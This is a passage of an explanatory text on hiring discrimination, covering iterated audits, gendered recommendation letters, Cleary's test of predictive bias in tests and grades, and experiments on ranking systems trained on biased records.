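Employers also create qualifications, since a first job counts as experience on the next application. In a standard audit, researchers send employers identical applications under different names and count the replies. This measures direct discrimination, but it can't detect the effect of earlier rejections because the researchers give every applicant the same record.

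Bohren and colleagues designed the iterated audit, which treats hiring as two stages and uses the applicant's record before the first stage as the reference qualification. It measures direct discrimination at each stage and how much unequal treatment at the first stage changes the records that employers see at the second.

Researchers applied for entry-level sales jobs at five American car-parts and car-sales companies: AutoZone, O'Reilly, Advance Auto, AutoNation and Napa. For each vacancy, they submitted applications from four invented people over three days. Two had distinctively white names and two had distinctively Black names, and one person in each pair had previously worked for a nearby automotive business. All four were high-school graduates who had taken a car-repair class. The table shows how many received a call.

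| | White name | Black name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| Experience | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

After adjustment for differences between cities, the callback gap between Black and white applicants without experience was 13 points. Experience raised the callback rate by about 10 points on average, but the table implies a gain of about 14 points for Black applicants, who had a harder time getting experience, and only 5 for white applicants. With about 1,000 applications, the difference between these gains falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

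To work out how many applicants would have gained experience, the researchers counted entry-level openings at the same companies and asked 107 hiring managers in the industry how often a callback leads to an offer. The median town had eight openings. The managers said callbacks lead to offers 55 per cent of the time for applicants without experience and 71 per cent for those with it, with little difference by race.

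In a simplified calculation, an inexperienced white applicant has a 14 per cent chance of an offer from each application (0.256 × 0.55), and an inexperienced Black applicant has a 7 per cent chance. If all of them apply for all eight jobs, and each application succeeds or fails independently, 70 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants get a first job. At the second stage, white applicants get about 7 more offers per hundred applications than Black applicants. The last column below shows how much of that gap would disappear if Black applicants had as much experience as white applicants.

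| Openings | White applicants with a first job | Black applicants with a first job | Later gap in offers per 100 applications | Share due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7.1 | 11% |
| 8 | 70% | 45% | 7.0 | 43% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 98% | 3.1 | 9% |

Few people of either race get experience when there is only one opening, and nearly everyone does when there are 50. Experience matters most in between, as Bohren and colleagues report. They estimate that systemic discrimination makes up nearly half of total discrimination in the median town, so a standard audit of experienced applicants would have detected only about half of the disadvantage.

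That share is sensitive to the assumptions. The count of openings covers only the five companies, but the invented applicants had gained their experience at any of the nearby automotive businesses. If real applicants can choose from 50 jobs rather than eight, the share in the simplified calculation falls from 43 to 9 per cent. The offer rates are managers' recollections rather than hiring records. Bohren and colleagues warn that the order of the calculation matters too. If we ask how much white applicants would lose by having only as much experience as Black applicants, the share is 28 per cent, because experience is worth less to white applicants.

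The researchers also chose these companies because an earlier audit of large American firms had found the widest racial gap in callbacks in this industry. Less discrimination would carry over in an industry with less of it in first jobs, so "half" shouldn't be read as an estimate for the whole labour market. But the mechanism requires only unequal access to first jobs and a reward for having had one. Bohren and colleagues explain the result the same way in the published version. A ranker without access to names would remove the 4-point gap among experienced applicants but would still put people with experience first.

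An early rejection can also leave the next employer knowing less about someone. In an online experiment, 199 recruiters saw workers' results on a first task and chose between them. They hired men 28 percentage points more often than women, although the two sexes had performed equally well. Another 501 people then each decided whether to hire one worker, and saw the worker's results only if a recruiter had picked that worker. Among workers with good results, men had a 24-point advantage, 9 points of which came from the missing information. Women with poor results seemed to gain slightly from having them hidden, though that estimate could be due to chance. This resembles the earlier models in which noisier scores hurt the most skilled members of a group.

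### Letters of recommendation

Standard audits often find little sex discrimination. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) pooled 37 American audits, covering 243,202 invented applications, and found no significant discrimination overall, though results varied by occupation. These audits hold the rest of the application fixed, including anything other people have written about the applicant.

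In their second field experiment, Bohren and colleagues let the letters vary. They wrote résumés for two science and engineering graduates, gave each résumé a man's name and a woman's name, and had ChatGPT write recommendation letters. The letters for men were more formal and positive and emphasized independence more. ChatGPT called one man "a self-driven, highly capable professional" and one woman "a diligent professional with strong communication skills".

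The researchers then recruited 296 hiring managers, who each rated four candidates and estimated each candidate's hourly wage. Some candidates had a man's name and a letter written for a man, some had a woman's name and a letter written for a woman, and some had a woman's name and a letter written for a man, with only the name and pronouns changed.

Men with men's letters got wage estimates 21 per cent higher than women with women's letters, and scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the likelihood of being recommended for the next stage. When women had the men's letters, both gaps shrank and were no longer statistically significant, and the wage estimates were slightly higher for women. The letters therefore accounted for essentially all of the disadvantage. An audit that gave both sexes the same letter would have correctly shown that these managers treated men and women alike, but it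 would have missed the disadvantage that came from the letters.

The experiment shows that differences between letters can produce a large gap in pay, but it used too few original letters to show how large the gap would usually be. ChatGPT first wrote four letters, one for each name. The researchers checked that these showed the expected differences in language, then asked for 25 similar letters per candidate. If one of the original letters for women happened to be weak, the later ones would have repeated the weakness. Measures of the obvious explanations, which were how much each letter talked about ability, leadership, independence and standing out, accounted for almost none of the gap.

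Letters by human referees differ in similar ways. *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found that letters for women seeking academic jobs in economics stressed ability less often and hard work more often than letters for men. *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner) analysed 6,400 letters and found that referees were less likely to recommend female, Asian, and Black or Hispanic candidates to top departments. But real candidates also differ in their work, and these studies can't control for this as completely as experiments with invented résumés can.

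### When people know about the bias

An employer who knows that a record is biased could allow for it. Bohren and colleagues tested this in earlier experiments, the first with 208 hiring managers who rated invented résumés from 1 to 10. The researchers told the managers that, in a previous audit, 34 per cent of white applicants and 14 per cent of equally qualified Black applicants had got past the first step for an entry-level job. A third of the résumés with white names listed entry-level experience. Among those with Black names, one set listed it at the same rate and another at half that rate.

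The managers rated the Black applicants with less experience 0.46 points below the white applicants. The name alone accounted for only 0.08 points of this gap, and the missing experience for 0.39. Managers counted the missing experience against Black applicants even when they knew the reason for it.

The evidence that managers failed to correct for past discrimination is weaker than it first appears. Every manager received the information, so we can't tell what they would have done without it. They may also have believed, reasonably, that a first job teaches useful skills. The estimate for experience does not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Imas registered the study (*Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit*, 2023) nine months after it had finished, too late to rule out choices made after seeing the data.

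A more abstract experiment avoids the question of skills. A hundred workers counted zeros in tables of numbers, and the researchers randomly assigned them to group A or group B. Other participants, the recommenders, predicted how many tables each worker had solved and earned a $2 bonus for a correct answer. They saw only a noisy score, which was on average one point too high for group A and one point too low for group B. They knew this and had to pass a test to show they understood it.

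Recommenders who couldn't see a worker's group predicted 0.85 fewer tables for group B than for equally productive members of group A. Those who could see the group had enough information to close the gap, but they closed only about half of it, to 0.46. Among workers with the same score, these informed recommenders gave group B 0.66 points more than group A, the same kind of reversal as when the employer added two points to Ben's score.

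A third set of people, the evaluators, saw a recommender's prediction instead of the score. They knew how the scores were biased and that these recommenders hadn't seen the groups. The gap was 0.95 points among evaluators who couldn't see the groups either and 1.04 among those who could, so seeing the groups didn't reduce it. One possible reason is that evaluators assumed the recommenders had already corrected for the bias. Employers who read grades or references are in much the same position, but they don't know the exact size of the bias.

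People misuse accurate information about groups too. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, asked evaluators to judge whether candidates had passed a performance bar on a maths and science test. The evaluators knew what share of men and women had passed, and could buy up to five clues about each candidate for 5 cents each. They showed no overall bias against either sex. But when 60 per cent of a candidate's own sex had passed, evaluators were 6 percentage points more likely to judge that the candidate had passed if 40 per cent of the other sex had passed than if 60 per cent had, although the other sex's results were irrelevant. Evaluators bought no clues in nearly a quarter of cases. They made mistakes 25 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent among evaluators who had to look at all five clues.

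Workers also react when they know about a bias. In another experiment by Bohren and colleagues, 100 people chose how many tables to solve, knowing that two companies would each pay them for the same tables. One company paid group A 30 cents extra and group B 30 cents less, while the other treated everyone equally. People solved fewer tables when they were in group B, so even the fair company paid them about 20 per cent less.

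In Coate and Loury's model, workers are discouraged from training because it does less for them. Group B's response looks similar, but the deduction here was a fixed amount, so an extra table was worth as much to them as to group A, at least while the pay stayed above zero. They may have worked less out of resentment, or because the whole task seemed less worthwhile. A fair employer who saw only their output could not have known why.

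## Whether grades and tests predict equally well for every group

Someone may lack experience because an earlier employer was prejudiced, and that lack of experience may still predict how well they will do the next job. Grades and test scores raise the same problem, which researchers can study by comparing scores with later performance. If members of group B do better work than members of group W who had the same score, the score understated what group B could do. Psychologists call any systematic difference of this kind differential prediction.

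### Cleary's test

The standard check comes from Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, a report on the SAT that became a journal article in 1968. Cleary called a test biased for members of a group if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" about them. To apply the test, a researcher collects scores and later performance for both groups and fits this equation:

performance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × score + *b*₂ × group + *b*₃ × (score × group) + error

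Group is 0 for members of group W and 1 for members of group B. Group W's line has an intercept (the predicted performance at a score of zero) of *b*₀ and a slope (the extra performance predicted for each extra point) of *b*₁. Group B's line has an intercept of *b*₀ + *b*₂ and a slope of *b*₁ + *b*₃. The researcher first tests whether the full equation fits better than one with the score alone. If it does, the lines differ in slope, intercept or both. The researcher then removes the product term to test whether the slopes differ, and removes the group term as well to test whether the intercepts differ.

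Suppose an employer compares test scores with job ratings out of 100 and finds these lines:

Group W: rating = 20 + 0.5 × score

Group B: rating = 14 + 0.5 × score

The slopes are equal, but group B's intercept is six points lower. Suppose also that the groups are the same size, their average scores are 70 and 58, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 12. If an employer ignores group membership and fits one line to everybody, the predicted rating is 10.6 + 0.6 × score.

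| Score | Average rating, group W | Average rating, group B | Prediction from one line | Error for group W | Error for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 46 | 40 | 41.8 | −4.2 | +1.8 |
| 64 | 52 | 46 | 49.0 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| 76 | 58 | 52 | 56.2 | −1.8 | +4.2 |

The single line underpredicts group W and overpredicts group B, so under Cleary's definition the test is biased in group B's favour.

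Unequal slopes produce errors that depend on the score. If group B's line were 26 + 0.4 × score, the two lines would cross at a score of 60. An employer who used group W's line for everyone would expect too much of group B members who scored above 60 and too little of those who scored below it.

Cleary compared how well SAT scores predicted the grades of Black and white students at three colleges. Most colleges kept no record of race, so at two of the three, judges identified Black students from the photographs in their files. At the two eastern colleges, the regression lines predicting grades from SAT scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. At the third college, in the southwest, Black students earned lower grades on average than the SAT predicted.

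### How well tests and grades predict job performance

A test's validity is the correlation between its scores and later performance. A validity of 0 means the scores are useless for prediction, and 1 means they predict perfectly. For decades psychologists cited a figure of around 0.5 for cognitive tests, which measure reasoning with words, numbers and shapes. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (Richardson and Norgate, 2015) urges caution about that figure because of the quality of the original data and the many corrections needed to reach it.

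One of these corrections is for range restriction. An employer has performance records only for the people it hired, and if it hired them on the test, their scores are closer together than those of all applicants. Suppose test scores and performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, and the employer hires everyone who scores above average. The correlation among those hired will be only 0.33, and the correction works back from that to 0.5.

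Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had often made this correction too large. Many studies test current employees who were hired by some other method, so their scores probably vary almost as much as applicants' scores do. Using a smaller correction and newer data, they estimated the validity of cognitive tests at 0.31 rather than 0.51. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, had the highest validity, at 0.42. For an employer who hires the top tenth of applicants on a cognitive test, the revision lowers the expected benefit from about 0.9 standard deviations of job performance to about 0.5.

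Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that hiring by interview also narrows the range of test scores if interviewers tend to prefer people who score well. Sackett's team answered that most studies don't report how the firm chose its employees, so nobody knows how much to correct for this. Other critics object that an average across all jobs hides the greater value of cognitive tests in complex work. Oh and colleagues are probably right that the range narrows somewhat, which would make the estimate of 0.31 a little low, but that doesn't justify going back to the estimate of 0.51.

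Philip Roth and colleagues pooled studies of grades and job performance in 1996 and estimated a correlation in the 0.30s after statistical corrections, about twice the uncorrected figure. Grades predicted performance better soon after graduation than years later.

### Predictions for Black and white workers

Much of the evidence on race comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which American public employment offices gave to job seekers. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* analysed 72 studies of this test, covering 6,290 Black workers and 11,923 nonminority workers. The studies usually measured job performance by supervisors' ratings.

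The average correlation between score and rating was 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for the others. The slopes differed significantly in only two studies. In the other 70, the intercepts differed significantly 26 times, and the Black workers' line was lower in 25 of those. In the typical study, a single line for everyone overpredicted the rating of a Black worker with an average score for the group by 0.13 standard deviations. The error was 0.05 for those with low scores and 0.18 for those with high scores. An employer who used one line would therefore not usually have underestimated the ratings Black workers later received.

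When the slopes are equal, the overprediction that results from applying group W's line to group B depends on three numbers:

overprediction = performance gap − (validity × score gap)

Black test-takers score about one standard deviation lower on tests like this one. With a validity of 0.19, that difference predicts a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations in supervisors' ratings. A review that the committee cites found a correlation of 0.20 between race and ratings, which corresponds to an actual gap of about 0.41 standard deviations. The test should therefore overpredict Black workers' ratings by about 0.22 standard deviations. This is close to the median difference in intercepts across the committee's 72 studies, which was 0.235, though the match is rough because the figures come from different studies with different corrections.

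The formula also shows why overprediction is weak evidence in a test's favour. Choosing people at random has a validity of 0, and by this measure it would overpredict Black workers' ratings by the full 0.41.

If the validity were 0.5 and the other numbers stayed the same, the result would be an underprediction of about 0.1. Studies that leave validity uncorrected could therefore get the direction of the error wrong. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, used corrected estimates and found that cognitive tests still typically overpredicted Black workers' performance, in both simple and complex jobs and whether or not the slopes differed.

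The answer for Hispanic workers is less settled. Berry and others reported in 2020 that cognitive tests underpredicted Hispanic workers' performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but they took the three numbers in the formula from separate sets of studies. *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021), which Berry wrote with Sackett and Zhang, used 119 studies that each supplied all three numbers. It found that the tests overpredicted performance by 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on the corrections. The second design is better because each study's numbers describe the same workers in the same jobs.

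A test can be less informative about one group even if it doesn't consistently overrate or underrate that group. Berry, Clark and McClure (2011), in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in the Criterion-Related Validity of Cognitive Ability Tests*, pooled results from jobs, colleges and the military, and found an average correlation between test scores and performance of 0.33 for white test-takers and 0.24 for Black test-takers. In the earlier models of noisy scores, a highly skilled member of the less precisely measured group was less likely to be selected than an equally skilled member of the other group.

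### Biased ratings, noisy scores and missing applicants

Supervisors may rate Black workers too low, which would make a test that predicts those ratings look more favorable to Black workers than it is. The National Academies committee cites a review of 74 studies in which white raters placed the average white worker above 64 per cent of Black workers. Black raters, who appeared in only 14 of the studies, placed the average Black worker above 67 per cent of white workers. If both groups of raters were judging similar workers, at least one group must have been wrong.

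Records of output don't depend on the supervisor's opinion. Across the 53 studies in another review, the correlation between race and performance was about the same for objective measures (0.21) as for ratings (0.20). But for direct measures of work, such as units produced, accidents and customer complaints, it was 0.16, compared with 0.22 for ratings of the same kind of performance. Those two correlations correspond to gaps of about 0.32 and 0.45 standard deviations. If prejudice explains the difference, removing it would cut the formula's overprediction from 0.26 to 0.13, assuming that the test predicts output as well as it predicts ratings. Unequal treatment can also affect output, for example if a manager gives Black salespeople the poorer territories.

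One study that measured performance objectively got the opposite result. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* compared the aptitude battery's scores with the output of 972 employees of a clothing manufacturer. The scores predicted output better for Black workers than for white workers, and using the same cutoff for both groups would have led the firm to underestimate Black applicants. A study of one company can't overturn dozens of others, but most of those relied on ratings of performance rather than objective measures.

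Noise in the scores can also create apparent overprediction. Suppose a test measures both groups without bias, and 80 per cent of the variation in scores within each group reflects real skill. The averages are again 70 for group W and 58 for group B. One person from each group scores 64. The member of group W scored below their group's average, probably partly through bad luck, so the best estimate of their skill is 65.2. The member of group B scored above their group's average, probably partly through good luck, so the best estimate is 62.8. If each point of skill adds half a point to a job rating, the member of group W will on average get a rating 1.2 points higher. Cleary's test would then show a bias in group B's favour.

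In *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce calculated how often this would mislead researchers. With typical figures and no true difference in intercepts, a study of 250 people would report a difference about 12 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. A study of 1,500 people would report one 46 per cent of the time, because the artificial difference is easier to detect in a larger sample. For the aptitude battery, though, noise of this size would produce a difference of only about 0.05 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the median difference the committee found.

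Kane and Mroch (2020), in *Orthogonal Regression, the Cleary Criterion, and Lord's Paradox*, point out that ordinary regression treats the score as free of error. This suits an employer who wants to predict performance from the score they have, but not a researcher who wants to know whether the test measures skill equally well in both groups. Methods that allow for error in the score can address the researcher's question, but they need strong assumptions about where the error comes from.

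Aguinis and colleagues also doubt the finding that slopes rarely differ, because most studies are too small to detect a difference. In one analysis of 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers, the test's validity was 0.15 for white workers and 0.10 for Black workers. They calculate that the analysis had only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a slope difference of that size. They estimate that using one prediction line for both groups could still lead an employer to reject about 250 of those Black workers wrongly. That number is large partly because the test is so weak. It predicts nearly the same performance for everyone, so a small change in the line moves many people across a cutoff near the average.

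Another problem is that researchers can observe job performance only for people who were hired. If a prejudiced manager holds group B to a higher standard, the test will seem to underpredict that group's performance, as in Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal. If the manager instead gives group B extra credit, the test will seem to overpredict it. In both cases, the same score could predict the same performance for both groups among all applicants.

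### Grades at college

College studies are larger than most job studies, but they measure college grades rather than job performance. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14,620 students at several of America's most selective colleges. Among students with similar backgrounds and school grades, those with the top SAT score of 1600 had first-year averages 0.42 points higher on a 4-point scale than those with 1200. The difference between school averages of 4.0 and 3.2 predicted a gap of less than 0.1 points in first-year averages.

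In The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024), Elaine Allensworth of the University of Chicago says that school grades predicted college graduation better than ACT scores in a study she co-wrote. That study followed a general population of high-school students, while Friedman and colleagues studied people whom elite colleges had already admitted. Many applicants to those colleges have nearly perfect grades, so their grades vary too little to predict much. Grades also partly reflect attendance, which may matter more for finishing a degree than for doing well at an elite college. An employer can't assume that either result applies to its own applicants.

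Friedman and colleagues then compared students with the same SAT score. At a score of 1400, students from less advantaged high schools had first-year grades that averaged 0.03 points lower than other students' grades, a difference that could be due to chance. Students from low-income families averaged 0.04 lower, and those whose parents had not been to college averaged 0.07 lower. Students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups averaged 0.11 lower, about the difference that 100 SAT points would predict. The study reports no bias because the scores did not underpredict grades for any disadvantaged group, but under Cleary's definition consistent overprediction is also bias.

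These colleges were allowed to consider race when they admitted every student in the data. If they accepted weaker essays or references from underrepresented applicants with a given score, those students might get lower grades than others with the same score, even if that score predicted the same grades for every group among all applicants. The study can't rule this out because it has grades only for people who enrolled.

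Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, used College Board data on 29,734 Black and 304,372 white students. They combined SAT scores with school grades and compared three models: one prediction line for everyone, lines with different intercepts, and lines with different intercepts and slopes. The third model fitted best in all 247 groups of entering students. A better fit shows that the lines differ but not by how much, and a 2022 analysis by Dahlke and Sackett concluded that the differences were small and mostly overprediction. Aguinis and Culpepper suggest several possible causes, including differences in how difficult students' courses are and in the mentoring colleges offer them.

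Predictions based on test scores can be too low for some lower-scoring groups. American women, for example, have long earned higher college grades than men with the same SAT scores, so a single prediction line for both sexes underestimates women's grades. Adding school grades to the prediction reduces the error because women tend to have better school grades. Women may also choose courses with more generous marking, which could explain part of the remaining difference.

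A-level grades in England have underpredicted how well a less privileged group does at university. In 2014 the Higher Education Funding Council for England reported that students from state schools were more likely to get a first or upper-second-class degree than students from private schools with the same A-level grades. One explanation is that private schools improve pupils' exam results more than their ability to do well at university. The same report found that ethnic minority students were less likely to get one of these degrees than white students with the same grades, so A-levels overpredicted the results of another disadvantaged group. That gap could also reflect how universities taught or marked those students, but a comparison of degree results can't show whether it does.

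### Bias in single questions

A test may contain unfair questions even if its total score predicts well. Cleary describes an earlier definition, from work with Thomas Hilton, under which a question is biased if a group does unexpectedly badly on it compared with the other questions. Researchers now usually compare how people from different groups with the same total score answer each question. Suppose that among people with a total of 58, 60 per cent of group W but only 45 per cent of group B answer a question about rowing correctly. The question may depend on knowledge of the sport that is unrelated to the skill being tested.

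In 2003 Roy Freedle, who had worked for the organization that developed the SAT, argued that its easier verbal questions put Black students at a disadvantage. Among students with the same total score, Black students did worse than white students on easy questions and better on hard ones. Freedle reasoned that easy questions use everyday words, whose meanings vary between communities, while hard questions use rare words that people mostly learn at school. He proposed a second score based only on the hard questions.

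Neil Dorans and other researchers at the same organization, the Educational Testing Service, objected that Freedle had used old data and a poor measure, and that his new score would be unfair. Much of a low scorer's result on hard questions is luck, so low scorers of every race would tend to look relatively better on such a score. In 2010, Maria Santelices and Mark Wilson re-examined the pattern using more recent tests taken by University of California students, and still found it on verbal questions when they compared Black and white students.

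The result makes the pattern harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the total score is too low. Because the method compares people with the same total, a group that does better on some questions must do worse on others. If every question understated group B's skill by the same amount, the method would not detect it.

### Accurate prediction and exclusion

A measure can pass Cleary's test and still exclude most of one group's best workers. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.3 in each of two equal-sized groups, W and B. Suppose also that the groups' averages differ by one standard deviation on the test and by 0.3 standard deviations in job performance. By the formula, the overprediction is 0.3 − (0.3 × 1), which is zero.

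If the employer takes the top tenth of applicants by score, it selects 17.4 per cent of group W and 2.6 per cent of group B, so group B gets 13 per cent of the places. If the employer could select on actual performance, group B would get 37 per cent. An applicant who would just make the top tenth on performance has a 27 per cent chance of being selected by the test if they belong to group W and a 6 per cent chance if they belong to group B.

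This happens because the groups differ much more in their scores than in their job performance. Cleary's test compares the performance of people with the same score. Using performance as the reference qualification instead means comparing how often people who perform equally well are selected. When the test is weak and the gap in scores is large, an employer generally can't satisfy both standards. The National Academies committee similarly concluded that using the aptitude battery without regard to race would bring very modest gains in performance while excluding many Black applicants.

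Employers can reduce the problem by adding or substituting measures on which groups differ less. James Outtz, in *The Role of Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment Selection*, reports that cognitive tests produce racial differences three to five times as large as other valid predictors do. The table uses Sackett and colleagues' validities for a cognitive test and a structured interview. It assumes that the racial gap on the interview is a quarter of the gap on the test and that scores on the two have a correlation of 0.2. The combined score uses the weights that best predict performance.

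| Ranking method | Validity | Score gap, in standard deviations | Group B's share of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.31 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Test and interview | 0.48 | 0.69 | 22% |
| Interview only | 0.42 | 0.25 | 39% |

Using the interview alone instead of the test alone improves prediction and raises group B's share. The trade-off appears only between the last two rows, where dropping the test lowers validity from 0.48 to 0.42 but raises group B's share from 22 to 39 per cent. Under the older validity estimate of 0.51 for cognitive tests, dropping the test would have lowered validity far more.

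Berry, Lievens and colleagues did this calculation in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* with six kinds of measure, including cognitive tests, tests of conscientiousness and questionnaires about past experience. Removing the cognitive test substantially reduced the exclusion of Black applicants. It had little or no effect on validity, because the other five measures already supplied most of what the test added. Employers still had to give up some validity to raise Black applicants' selection rate to four-fifths of the rate for white applicants.

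These results depend on the revised validities, which are still disputed, and on estimates of the racial gap for each measure. Some gaps look small because researchers measured them among people already hired. Among applicants, the gaps on work samples, in which people do part of the job, can be close to those on written tests.

Colleges can also read the same score differently depending on an applicant's background. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine found that reporting their scores made high-achieving applicants whose parents had not been to college 2.4 times as likely to be admitted. A score that is low for an elite college can be impressive for the applicant's school, and a college that dropped the test would not see it.

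### When the outcome is also unfair

All of these comparisons take the later rating or grade as the standard. Ben, whose real skill was 62, scored 58 on the employer's test. Suppose a fair supervisor rates each worker at their real skill, and group W's scores are accurate. Ben then gets a rating of 62 and a member of group W with the same score gets 58, so Cleary's test correctly shows that the employer's test underpredicts group B's ratings by four points.

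Suppose the supervisor marks members of group B down by four points. Ben's rating falls to 58, which matches the prediction, and the test's bias no longer shows in the results. If the supervisor marks them down by six points, Ben gets 56 and the test appears to favour group B. A ranker trained on these ratings would add the supervisor's prejudice to its scores, and its predictions would look accurate when checked against the same ratings.

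Replacing the supervisor with a fair one would reveal the four points but not the eight that Ben lost through his schooling, because any accurate supervisor would rate him lower for those eight. Cleary's test can't show whether the employer should count them against him.

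## Experiments that train ranking systems on biased records

Researchers can invent records and add a known bias to them. Because they know who should have come first, they can measure how much of the bias ends up in the ranking. This can reveal bias that an employer would miss by checking a ranker against a prejudiced supervisor's ratings.

### Three routes from the record to the ranking

A learned ranker can go wrong because its features are biased, because its labels are biased, or because the employer has outcome data only for the people it selected.

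Suppose an employer trains a ranker to predict a fair supervisor's ratings from its skills test. The test scores Walt accurately at 70 but understates everyone in group B by four points, so Ben gets 58 instead of 62. A training program that knows each worker's group will find that group B's ratings run four points above their scores, and will correctly predict 62 for Ben. If the builders withhold the group, the program has to fit one line to everybody. With groups of equal size, average scores of 70 and 58, and a standard deviation of 12 in each group, that line is

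predicted rating = 66 + 0.933 × (score − 64)

It gives Ben 60.4, which is too low, and Walt 71.6, which is too high. If only one training record in twenty came from group B, Ben would get 58.4, because the line would be fitted mostly to group W's records.

Now suppose the employer has corrected the test, so Ben scores 62, but a prejudiced supervisor marks every member of group B down by six points. A program that is given each person's group learns the penalty and predicts 56 for Ben. Without that information, it predicts 58.7 for anyone who scores 62. That is too low, but members of group W with the same score get the same prediction, so Ben's rank suffers little.

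| Training records | Prediction for Walt | Prediction for Ben | Walt's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real skill, for comparison | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Biased test, group known | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Biased test, group withheld | 71.6 | 60.4 | 11.2 |
| Biased ratings, group known | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Biased ratings, group withheld | 67.3 | 58.7 | 8.6 |

Withholding group membership from the ranking system hurts Ben when the test is biased and helps him when the ratings are biased. An employer who doesn't know where the bias is can't tell in advance whether withholding it will hurt or help him.

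Recording outcomes only for interviewed candidates can harm Ben even if every score and rating is accurate. Suppose he went to a college whose graduates the employer has interviewed only five times. A fifth of its graduates would get the job if interviewed, twice the usual rate, but there is a 33 per cent chance that none of those five did. If none did, a ranker trained on these records would put Ben's chances near zero. The employer would then interview neither him nor later graduates of the college, so no new record would correct the mistake. But if recruiters chose the five for some strength that the file doesn't show, the ranker will overestimate the college's other graduates.

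### Deleting the group label

Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, tested what happens when a ranker trained on biased labels isn't given sex or ethnicity. They built FairCVtest, a set of 24,000 invented résumés, each with a photograph of a real face and 12 qualifications, such as education, experience and languages. They gave every résumé a fair score, using a formula with weights based on a recruitment expert's advice, then made biased versions of the scores by penalizing people for their sex or their ethnic group. They trained small neural networks on 19,200 résumés, used them to score the other 4,800, and looked at who ranked in the top 100.

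| Labels | Inputs besides qualifications | Men | Women | Three ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Sex and ethnicity | 51% | 49% | 33%, 34%, 33% |
| Biased | Sex and ethnicity | 87% | 13% | 90%, 9%, 1% |
| Biased | None | 50% | 50% | 32%, 34%, 34% |
| Biased | Photograph | 77% | 23% | 53%, 31%, 16% |
| Biased | Photograph, with sex and ethnicity filtered out | 50% | 50% | 35%, 30%, 35% |

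In the third row, deleting sex and ethnicity removed the bias completely because the researchers had generated the qualifications without regard to either, so no qualification could act as a proxy. Adding a photograph brought much of the bias back, although the software that turned the photographs into numbers had been trained only to recognize faces. For the last row, the researchers retrained that software with a penalty for producing numbers that revealed a person's sex or ethnicity.

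Real résumés also contain text, so a follow-up, *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023), added short biographies from the web. Women made up 48 per cent of the top 1,000 candidates when the system was trained on fair labels and 27 per cent when it was trained on biased ones. Their share recovered to 47 per cent after the researchers filtered the photographs and removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of sex from the biographies.

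The follow-up also tested whether separate programs could predict people's sex from each ranker's internal calculations. The best program was right 90 per cent of the time for the biased ranker and 54 per cent for the filtered one, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It was right 65 per cent of the time for the ranker trained on fair labels, even though that ranker treated the sexes almost equally. Being able to predict sex from a ranker's calculations therefore doesn't show that the ranker discriminates.

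In both studies, the rankers without information about sex matched the biased labels less closely than the rankers with it. An employer who chose a ranker by accuracy on its own records would pick the one that discriminates.

In *Study of the influence of a biased database*, Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025) simulated 5,000 past vacancies for training and 500 for testing, each with five candidates. Every candidate had five measures of merit, five irrelevant characteristics that a recruiter might hold against them, and five proxies, each correlated with one of those characteristics. The researchers varied the amount of bias and the strength of the proxies. In one scenario, the recruiter discarded 3, 19, 50, 81 or 97 per cent of profiles because of the irrelevant characteristics and hired the best remaining candidate.

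This design means that the person hired was the best of the five candidates about 97, 81, 51, 26 or 20 per cent of the time, depending on the discard rate. At the highest rate, the training labels were no better than picking a candidate at random.

The researchers trained five standard methods on 100 simulated datasets for each setting and counted how often each method picked the best candidate. Training on fair decisions gave a success rate of about 97 per cent. With biased records the rate was as low as 55 per cent, but that figure comes from a second scenario, in which stereotypes caused some candidates to do worse on tests. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, but the researchers hadn't fully tuned the complex ones. The method that scored candidates by the outcomes of similar past candidates sometimes did better after training on mildly biased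 records, but it was the weakest when the records were fair.

When the bias was heaviest, deleting the irrelevant characteristics improved accuracy by around 25 per cent on average if their correlation with the proxies was 0.2. At a correlation of 0.8, deletion made little difference. Logistic regression gave little weight to the proxies while the characteristics were in the data, and more once they were deleted.

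Wang and colleagues take this as support for anonymous résumés and ask how an employer could keep every correlation below 0.2. That might not be enough, because many details of a real résumé can indicate the same characteristic, such as the person's sex, whereas each proxy in their simulation indicated a different one. If 25 details each have a correlation of 0.2 with sex and are unrelated to each other apart from that link, the best combination of them has a correlation of 0.71 with sex.

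### Correcting a grade for its causes

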